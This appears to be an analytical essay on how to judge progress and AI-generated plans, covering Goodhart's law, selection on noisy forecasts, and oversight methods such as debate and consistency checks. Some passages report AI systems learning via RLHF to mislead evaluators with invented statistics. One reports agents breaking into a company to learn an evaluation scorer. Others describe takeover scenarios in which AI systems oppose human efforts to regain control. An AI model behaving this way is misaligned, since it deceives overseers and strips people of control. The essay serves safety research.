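Judging the progress of a whole society meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A nurse sees hundreds of newborns and learns within days whether she was right about each one, but a person lives through only one stretch of one country's history, and the results of a reform may take thirty years to appear. People misjudge long trends in predictable ways and get almost no feedback to learn from. Their confidence is not evidence of accuracy either, since Kahneman was confident in his assessments of officer candidates even though they predicted performance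 poorly.

### The missing outcome

All of these comparisons between experts and formulas need an outcome that both sides accept. Researchers can check whether an offender was convicted again or what grades a student earned, but they cannot look up whether civilisation improved between 1975 and 2025. Without that answer, they cannot measure whether experts or formulas judge progress more accurately.

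Dawes considers a milder version of this problem. A graduate school might want students who will eventually flourish in their profession, but it has no precise definition of flourishing and would have to wait at least twenty years to measure it. He recommends adding up things that almost certainly go with flourishing, such as intelligence and past achievement. He says that people who suspect experts would predict such distant outcomes better have had 25 years to produce an example and have not done so.

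That is a good reply about prediction, but measuring progress also requires deciding what counts as progress. Dawes's method requires people to know whether each cue should raise or lower the score. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer child deaths are better, but people disagree about churchgoing, which some would add to the total, some would subtract and others would leave out. Even random weights did well in Dawes's examples because every cue had the correct sign, and no data can supply the sign when people disagree about values.

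The reassuring finding that weights hardly matter is also less reliable here. Dawes notes that it generally holds as long as the cues are not negatively correlated. Take two standardised cues, *X* and *Y*, whose correlation is *r*. One person gives *Y* double weight and another gives *X* double weight. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

If two people score progress using the same two standardized cues, and each gives double weight to a different cue, the correlation between their scores depends on *r*, the correlation between the cues. If the cues are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at 0.80, and the two people will mostly agree. The correlation between their scores falls to 0.50 if *r* is −0.5, and to zero if *r* is −0.8. Indicators of progress often move in opposite directions, as when incomes rise while wildlife declines, so the choice of weights matters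 most in the cases that people argue about.

One could try to supply the missing outcome by asking people how their lives are going. Dawes took this approach to marital happiness, using a formula that subtracts how often a couple fight from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy ones had sex more often than they fought. A researcher could look for the indicators that best predict how people rate their lives, but the weight given to each indicator would depend on which question people were asked. National income correlates much more closely with answers on the Cantril Ladder than with direct ratings of satisfaction, so a formula fitted to the ladder would probably give income far more weight.

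Measuring something can also change how people rate it. When Dawes tested the marriage formula in Oregon, its correlation with happiness was 0.40. Thornton repeated the test in Texas and found a correlation of 0.81, perhaps because the couples there rated their happiness after counting their fights. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the story of a woman who did the counting and decided to divorce. People who have just read a list of improving indicators may likewise rate their society more highly, and their ratings would then be poor evidence that the indicators were the right ones.

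Some critics would object more generally that a civilisation is unique, so frequencies from other cases don't apply to it. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection about patients by imagining a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once with one of two revolvers. One has one bullet in its six chambers and the other has five. The odds should matter to him even though he will play only once. But the prisoner knows how many bullets each revolver holds, while someone estimating the odds for a civilisation has to choose a group of similar cases, and different groups can give very different answers.

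The contests do support using formulas for the factual questions that a judgment of progress depends on. One such question is whether child mortality has fallen in a country with no recent survey, since a later survey can show who was right. UN IGME combines sources that disagree by fitting a smooth curve to them. This is a fixed rule, and it probably does better than an official who decides case by case which survey to believe.

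A fixed rule is also consistent, an advantage that can be established without knowing the true outcome. If a person looks at the same figures on Monday and Friday and reaches opposite conclusions about progress, at least one conclusion is wrong by her own standards. A formula using her weights would give the same answer on both days, but it would not correct a bias in those weights.

### People choose the cues and a rule combines them

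Dawes thinks that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, so they should leave the combining to a formula. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did.

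Denver tried this division of labour on a question of values. In 1974 its police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop attackers more reliably, and opponents said it would cause much worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, then asked ballistics experts to rate bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each factor should count, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old standard one and injured people less than either the old bullet or the proposed hollow-point.

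Much of the result came from separating the questions, not from the equal weights. The chosen bullet was better than the old one on every count, so it would have beaten it with any weights. The weights mattered only in choosing among the eight bullets that had no clearly better rival. The council's approval is valuable because it shows that the people involved found the answer acceptable, but there was no known outcome to check the answer against.

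The equal weights weren't quite equal either. The ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost identical, so avoiding injury in effect counted twice as much as stopping power, though nobody had decided that it should. A progress index that included newborn deaths, deaths under five and life expectancy would count child survival three times in the same way. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income. Equal weighting is a defensible opinion about what matters, but Dawes's results don't support it, because they concern how well a formula predicts an outcome.

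People would also have to choose the cues before seeing how they changed, since anyone choosing afterwards could select cues that give the result they want. Proposals for betting markets on chosen measures divide the work in a similar way and face the same problem. People can then use the rule to see how the answer changes with the weights. In the earlier example, where health improved by 3 and the environment worsened by 2, life as a whole improved for anyone who gave health a weight above 0.4. A committee whose members favour weights between 0.5 and 0.8 can therefore agree that there was progress without agreeing on a single weight. If their weights range from 0.3 to 0.8, they will disagree, but they will know that the disagreement is about how much the environment matters, not about the facts.

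## What changes when an AI plan is chosen for its projected figures

A committee that has agreed on its indicators and weights could use the same rule to judge the last fifty years and an AI system's plan for the next fifty. But a good result would mean much less for the plan, because its figures are forecasts, somebody picked it because those figures look good, and the society it describes may be unlike those where people learned what such figures mean.

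Forecasts go wrong even when the forecasters have nothing to gain, as the World Bank's changing projections of poverty in 2030 show. When the planner makes the forecast itself, one mistake can spoil both the plan and the check on it. Suppose a planner's model greatly overstates how well a cheap drug prevents malaria. Even an honest planner will then build its plan around the drug and project very few malaria deaths, so the projected figures will look best for malaria, where the plan is weakest.

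An AI planner may generate thousands of plans and submit the one with the best projections. This makes the projections less reliable, because a plan is more likely to come first if errors in its projections make it look better than it is. The UN's estimates of child mortality over the last fifty years don't have this selection bias, because nobody chose that history for its figures. An error in those estimates could as easily make the record look too bad as too good.

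An indicator can also stop tracking the things it used to track. In the societies that statisticians have studied, incomes mostly rose when employers needed workers, so higher income was a fair sign that workers could also bargain, strike and vote for parties that courted them. A plan in which machines do nearly all the work might raise incomes without giving people any of that power. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this kind of failure "extremal". A strong search for high-scoring plans can go beyond the range in which the measure tracks the goal. Trying a weaker search first may give no warning, because it stays within that range.

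These problems are versions of *Goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Others shortened this from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. How much harm targeting a measure does depends on the errors in the measure.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose that each plan's score is its true value plus an error:

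score = true value + error

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 units. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans scores on average about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4 units. Because true value and error vary equally, the plan's true value is on average half its score, or about 2.7 units.

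For other spreads, the expected true value of a plan with a given score is

score × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the variance of the true values and *b* is the variance of the errors. If the errors have three times the spread of the true values, *b* is 9 and only a tenth of the score is real. The best of 10,000 plans would then score about 12.2 and be worth about 1.2. Less reliable forecasts thus produce a more impressive winning score and a worse winning plan.

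Selecting by score still helps, since a plan worth 2.7 units is far better than the average plan, worth nothing, and better than the highest-scoring of 100 plans, worth about 1.8. But if a familiar policy is reliably worth 3 units, a committee that believes the plan's score of 5.4 will reject the better option. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because someone who knows the spreads of true values and errors can discount the score. But people learn the spread of errors from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and nobody has such a record for incomprehensible plans.

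The errors may also depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this by adding the covariance *c* between true value and error. The share of a high score that is real becomes

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

A negative *c* means that worse plans tend to have errors more in their favor. This would happen if planners improved the figures by sacrificing whatever the figures omit. With *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2, the share is −1/6, so six extra points of score go with one unit less of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result assumes that true values vary more than errors, which rules out a negative share. That assumption is reasonable for a good measure, but hard to justify for forecasts about a society that has never existed.

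### When a few huge errors decide the winner

If the errors in plans' projected figures are normally distributed, they are rarely much larger than usual. If their distribution has a heavy tail, as that of deaths in war does, a few errors can be enormous, and an AI that searches widely will find the plans that have them.

Suppose a forecasting model is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 plans and overstates the value of the other by hundreds or thousands of units, whether that plan is good or bad. Whenever the search includes such plans, the one with the largest overstatement ranks first, and its true value is no better than average. The table compares this model with the model whose errors are normally distributed and have the same spread as the true values.

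| Plans compared | Normal errors: best score | Normal errors: expected true value of the winner | Rare huge errors: expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The model with rare errors is the better guide when the planner compares 100 plans, but it is worthless when the planner compares 10,000. Testing the model in advance might not reveal this, because an evaluator who checked its forecasts for 100 randomly chosen plans would have a 90% chance of finding them all correct.

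Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider what happens when someone accepts any option that scores above a threshold and the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of an accepted option falls back to the average across all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

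Choosing the plan with the best projected figures can leave people worse off than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when a measure's errors follow a power law, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. For one choice of parameters, the average true value is 1 across all options but only about 1/400 among those that score above 20.

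Real errors may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. In most of their tests the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But both were small models that judged short texts, and a forecast of a whole society can go badly wrong in many more ways. The possible size of the error also depends on the indicator. A projection can understate child deaths by at most the number that would really occur under the plan, because the projected number can't fall below zero, but there is no such limit on how much it can overstate income.

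*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system exactly, nobody can measure the tail of the error, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful. The table illustrates the last step. Of the four search sizes, 100 plans is the best for the model with rare errors, but an evaluator could not have worked that out without knowing how rare the errors were.

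Maier and colleagues also call the harmful outcome a plausible default. That is harder to accept, because not knowing the shape of a distribution's tail is not evidence that the tail is heavy, and the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. Their argument does show that a planner's good record under a weak search is poor evidence of how it will perform under a much stronger one.

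### Human approval is also a score with error

If a committee ignored the figures and approved whichever plan seemed best to its members, the same calculation would apply, because their approval is also true value plus error. With normal errors, the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans is 3.85 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between score and true value. For Illinois students' grades, Dawes reported correlations of 0.33 for judges and 0.60 for a formula with equal weights. With those correlations, the winning plan would be worth 1.3 units if people chose it and 2.3 if the formula did. Nobody knows the correlations for plans, and the errors in approval may also have a heavy tail, since a few plans might appeal to people enormously for bad reasons.

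Developers already optimise AI systems for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they train a language model to give answers that people rate highly, usually by way of a second model that imitates the ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers tried two versions of the training for the questions and one for the programs. In all three cases approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose sharply:

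| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators usually ran. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs, so they had not become lazier.

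These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human part of the study. They accept that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, but doubt that the study shows how often ordinary training has that effect.

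Because the reward model never saw the passage, the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but it may be a better guide to plans that people can't understand. A committee judging such a plan is in much the same position as that reward model, since it can reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct. The comparison is imperfect because a capable planner might know the right answer when the language model in the experiment did not. Even so, the corrected run suggests that honest answers earned more reward once the judge could check them against the text, and a committee can do much less of that checking when it can't understand the plan.

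Newer persuasion research tested much stronger AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with at most 34% after talking to any group of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much in extra charity donations as professional canvassers.

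The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of their claims. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People also hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

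None of the proposals had a known right answer, so the experiments can't show that AI systems persuaded people to support worse policies. Among participants who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for opinions people can revise, but less so for approving a plan, because a committee needs to be convinced only on the day it votes.

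### Which judge is easier to mislead

People's failure to understand a plan probably adds more error to their approval of it than to a count of its outcomes. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, writes that chess masters could once have graded a computer's moves, but their grades became meaningless when computers surpassed them. If an AI system recommended a better treatment than any doctor would choose, doctors might mark it as a mistake. Measured outcomes don't depend on human understanding in this way, and Manheim notes that accident counts still show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. But accident counts record what has happened, while the accuracy of a projected count depends on how well the model that produced it represents the new society. People may be no better at judging that model than at judging the plan.

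A formula is in one respect easier to exploit than a committee, because a planner can run it on millions of plans with very little computation but can't put a million plans before a committee. This limit protects the committee less than it seems to, because a planner can search against a model that imitates the committee, as RLHF does. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, answers tuned to such imitations also persuaded real evaluators. A capable system may also investigate the judge directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

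In other respects, people's approval is easier to exploit than a projected figure. To make projected child deaths look low, an AI planner needs an error in the forecasting model or a loophole in the definition, and outsiders can search for both. It can win approval through anything that influences people, including flattery, fear and a large volume of arguments. It can also change its argument for each listener, while a loophole in a definition stays the same until somebody closes it.

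Projected figures and intuition are also less independent than they seem. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments persuaded people with factual claims, and a projected death rate is such a claim. A committee that reads the planner's case before voting will probably rely on the planner's figures as well as its own impressions, so any error in the projections will also affect its decision to approve the plan.

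For deaths and other outcomes that people can define in advance, projected figures are probably a better guide than intuition, as long as someone other than the planner makes the projection. If the planner supplies both the forecast and the explanation, most of that advantage disappears, because both the figures and people's intuitions would depend on the planner's word.

### How good figures could coexist with lost influence

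In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a future that goes wrong even though many of the figures are right. His argument starts from the fact that machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure easily. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) sets out the steps that follow. People give AI systems easily measured targets in policing, law-making and business because the systems get results, and then hand over more and more decisions. Eventually the targets no longer match what people care about, but by then people cannot regain control of the decisions.

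The figures would give little warning. In Christiano's account, people really do get richer for a while, and a country that restrains its AI systems falls behind. The appearance of prosperity is one of the easily measured goals the systems pursue, so informed people could honestly disagree about whether things are going well. In a comment on the essay, Christiano added that videos of the world might still look fine to human raters after things had gone wrong, and that recognizing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

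Clarke gives five reasons why people might fail to change course:

- Anyone who gives up the systems loses ground to competitors.
- Influential people profit from the systems and resist regulation.
- The clear metrics are probably rising, so it is uncertain whether anything is wrong.
- Society can no longer function without the systems.
- The systems themselves oppose the change.

Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and each chief needed guns because the others had them, but the Māori as a whole lost much of their control over their future. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagines people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". If people in this scenario later wanted to take the work back, AI systems opposed to this would be doing almost everything in the world.

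Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems gradually take over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

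Ordinary people could lose influence over what the economy produces even while their incomes rise. Suppose an economy's total income grows from 100 to 1,000, and the part that goes to ordinary people grows from 60 to 120. Their income has doubled, and poverty figures would improve. But their share of all spending has fallen from 60% to 12%, so businesses have far less reason to make what they want. The committee could choose a plan with this result for its projected income and poverty figures without realising that ordinary people would lose this influence.

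### Objections to the argument about influence

In a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that most people already live among processes they don't understand, such as an Amazon warehouse, and that this isn't inherently bad. But some people do understand the warehouse and could explain it to a regulator, which isn't true of an incomprehensible AI plan. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano describes an AI system that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

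Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the systems would be so hard to follow at the stage when people could still prevent the failure. In his comments on Clarke's essay, he expects AI systems at that stage to replace individual workers rather than whole institutions, and to communicate in ordinary language. Society might then be about as easy to understand as it is now, though he says this is not a strong argument. He also questions whether pursuing a measured target is always worse than acting without one. People might prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke agrees, but replies that each such choice, though sensible, could make these systems harder to remove later, when they are more powerful.

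Carl Shulman objects that a world with good figures and little human influence would not last. If people still had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to repair the damage. If they could no longer do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agrees that this period could look quite brief from the outside. If Shulman is right, the failure would eventually show in the figures, but too late for anyone to act on it. Christiano's median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes what failure might look like and does not predict it.

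The scenario is also hard to test, because if incomes and survival improve whether a plan works or fails unnoticed, their improvement isn't evidence for either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues' version is easier to test because some kinds of influence can be measured, for example by the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from people's earnings. If those shares held steady while AI systems took over more of the work, their argument would be much weaker.

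## Figures compared with other ways to judge a plan nobody understands

Figures can be a poor guide to an AI system's plan and still be the best one available. One way to test whether they are is to give several judges the same plan and compare what each would do with it.

Suppose an AI planner offers forty poor countries a ten-year plan. It projects that child deaths worldwide will fall from 4.9 million a year to 2 million, compared with about 4 million on present trends, and that extreme poverty will fall from 811 million people to 200 million. AI systems would adjust prices, loans, crops and medical supplies millions of times a day, for reasons no person can follow. The countries' own clinics, grain stores and tax offices would run alongside the new system for six years. The countries would then close them to save money, and nobody could rebuild them quickly.

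Three futures are consistent with everything in the planner's documents:

- The plan works.
- The plan fails early. A treatment it relies on is useless, and child deaths start rising in the second year.
- The plan fails late. It works until the eighth year, when the new system breaks down and far more children die than would have died without it.

### Projected figures and first reactions

To use projected figures well, the evaluator needs a forecasting model the planner did not build, indicators chosen in advance, and a projection of what would happen without the plan. These would expose a plan worse than the present trend, and an independent model might also show that the treatment is useless. The late failure is much harder to catch, because a projection includes a breakdown only if somebody thought to model it. The planner may also have picked this plan from thousands because errors made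 its figures look good.

AI forecasters do have real skill on short questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could search the news. They used the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The forecaster scored 0.152 on 1,587 questions, but people learned the answers to those questions within months. That is some reason to trust a forecast for the plan's first year, and very little reason to trust one for its eighth.

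A panel of citizens could instead hear a short description and vote at once. They might catch something repugnant that the indicators left out. Most people would immediately object, for example, if the plan lowered child deaths by taking infants from their parents. But this plan contains nothing like that. Some citizens would like that it saves children, and others would dislike having machines run the grain supply. They would react the same way whichever of the three futures lay ahead, so their vote would not help predict which one would happen.

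First reactions are also noisy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that when human judges compared two answers to a complex question, they contradicted themselves on about a third of the pairs if the order of the answers was switched. A large panel would average out much of this noise, but not a bias that a persuasive planner had given all its members.

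### Explanation and debate

Having an AI system explain the plan first might not help the panel judge it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false answer. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, people's accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The adviser defended the false answer about half the time, so anyone who always believed it would have been right about half the time.

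In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge needs to understand only the points in dispute. In the same study, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

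The improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy after a debate may still be no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people in this part of the study, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy further.

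Debaters can also win with tricks that are unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AI systems argue over who was guilty in four detective stories. In some versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. Among 369 people, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary attempts at persuasion may have less effect.

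AI judges could read far more of the plan than people could, but debate does not reliably make them more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models, reducing the share of wrong answers the judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

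The second condition is hard to meet when nobody understands the plan. If a critic points out that the plan needs 40 million doses in its third year from a factory that can make 10 million, anyone can check by calling the factory. But if the flaw that causes the late failure comes from how millions of daily price changes interact, the critic can describe it only in terms that the judge can't check, and the planner can deny it in the same terms.

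Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.95 in juries drawn from one family of models and 0.7 in juries drawn from another. Nine such judges would be worth about 1.05 or 1.4 independent judges. If all nine learned from similar data that supply systems of this kind never break down, their unanimous approval would mean hardly more than one approval.

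### Consistency checks on the evaluator

People can catch an evaluator contradicting itself without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI evaluator gives the plan a 70% chance of bringing child deaths below 3 million in its tenth year, and an 80% chance of bringing them below 2 million. At least one forecast must be wrong, because any number below 2 million is also below 3 million, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

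*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced this method for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. One of the systems tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. Rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. Yet in 20% of such positions, rotation changed Leela's assessment by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and in about one in a thousand it changed it by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can recognise those errors. A deliberate search for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing.

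Language models in 2023 often failed simple checks on their forecasts, but most of the newer models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on them. Choosing between closely matched options is harder. Feng and colleagues found that even the best AI judges they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a correlation above 0.9 between consistency and accuracy for some kinds of check, although other kinds revealed little. But when they built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, its forecasts did not become more accurate. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that one method removed every contradiction they measured but made the forecasts about 4% worse by Brier score.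 A model they trained to remove contradictions eliminated 82% to 90% of them and improved the score by 9%. That model used the reasons behind each forecast, and without them the improvement was less than 3%.

Consistency checks can therefore disqualify a careless evaluator, but passing them is weak evidence that the plan is good. An evaluator that wrongly believes the new supply system can't fail may draw consistent conclusions from that belief. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes such tests as measuring whether choices conform to a stated standard, regardless of the outcome. Comparing several evaluators doesn't solve this problem. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) points out that logical consistency can't show that judges who agree are correct.

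A consistent story is also weaker evidence when the person telling it is better at inventing stories. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and coherent, and Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. A superintelligent Bob could easily invent one, so its coherence would prove very little.

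### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed dividing such decisions in two. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders in a betting market would estimate whether a policy would raise it. They would bet on the future value of the measure if the government adopts the policy, and separately on its value if the government does not. The government would adopt the policy if the market prices clearly implied that it would raise welfare. The organisers would then cancel the bets whose condition was not met and return the money.

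A prediction market has an advantage for a plan that nobody understands, because nobody has to understand all of it or persuade a committee. A chemist who knows that a treatment in the plan is useless can profit by betting against the plan, and the bet lowers the price that the government will look at. Traders also have a reason to correct prices that contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues note that if a forecaster gave each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, someone could bet against both forecasts and be certain to gain.

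The proposal leaves the hardest question about values to the voters, who must still decide what counts as welfare and how much. It can also mistake correlation for cause. Suppose a good economy and a bad one are equally likely. Welfare will be 70 in a good economy and 50 in a bad one, and the plan would lower it by 2 in either case. If traders expect the government to approve the plan 80% of the time in a good economy and 20% of the time in a bad one, their forecasts should be

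with the plan: 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64

without the plan: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The plan appears to add ten points even though it does harm, because approval is a sign of a good economy. The government could reduce this distortion by making some decisions by lottery, regardless of the economy and the market price.

Choosing when the bets pay out is also difficult. Bets that pay out in the fifth year would miss a failure in the eighth, but bets that pay out in the fifteenth would tie up traders' money for most of that time. If the late failure also destroyed the banks, a trader who had foreseen it could not collect, so people would have the least reason to reveal what they knew about the worst outcomes. No national government appears to have tried the proposal, so the evidence comes mostly from forecasts of much nearer events.

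### What experiment can settle

All of these ways to judge a plan would be more useful if somebody could check the judgments they produce. Carlsmith, who writes about AI safety research, divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they mainly check whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, they can test ideas by experiment, as in biology and physics, or by proof, as in mathematics. In the rest, which he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He considers people's record on conceptual research fairly weak because disagreements in philosophy and politics last so long.

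"Is this future good?" is mostly a question for argument rather than experiment. Whether child deaths will fall has a factual answer, but Carlsmith groups forecasts of the distant future with philosophy because nobody knows the answer when they must judge the forecast. The question also includes whether it would be good for people to live longer while AI systems manage their food and credit, which no later measurement would settle. Trying the plan in one province would let people test part of the question by checking whether fewer children died there.

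Experiments can also test how well people and AI systems judge plans. Carlsmith suggests hiding recent events from an AI system and checking whether it can forecast them. For example, a system that had seen no data after 2015 could estimate child mortality for 2024, and a good estimate would have to account for the slowdown in its decline. Researchers could plant errors in plans and see whether a panel finds them with the help of AI debaters, or build a simple simulated society and test forecasts of what happens in it.

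These tests would show which judges are hopeless and might justify some trust in the others. But a judge who finds errors planted in plans that people understand may still miss natural errors in a plan nobody understands. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a large crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

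### Refusal and reversible steps

The evaluator could instead refuse every plan that people can't understand. That requires no forecast and would prevent both failures, but it would reject the plan even if it would have worked, and people would never find out what they had lost. Compared with present trends, a working plan would save roughly ten million children over the decade, with the number saved each year rising from zero to 2 million.

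Approving the plan one reversible step at a time is a compromise. It requires a way back after each step, a count that arrives before the next one, and harm that appears quickly enough to be counted. The size of the step matters too. Suppose the plan would cut deaths among newborns from 17.2 to 12 per 1,000. In a trial with 2,000 births under the plan and 2,000 in a comparison area, there would be about 24 deaths and 34. Chance alone typically moves such a difference by

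√(24 + 34) ≈ 8 deaths

so a gap of ten could easily be luck. With 100,000 births in each area, there would be about 1,200 deaths and 1,720, and a gap of 520 is nearly ten times what chance typically produces. But in a country with a high birth rate, 100,000 births a year means an area of about three million people, which is a large group to experiment on.

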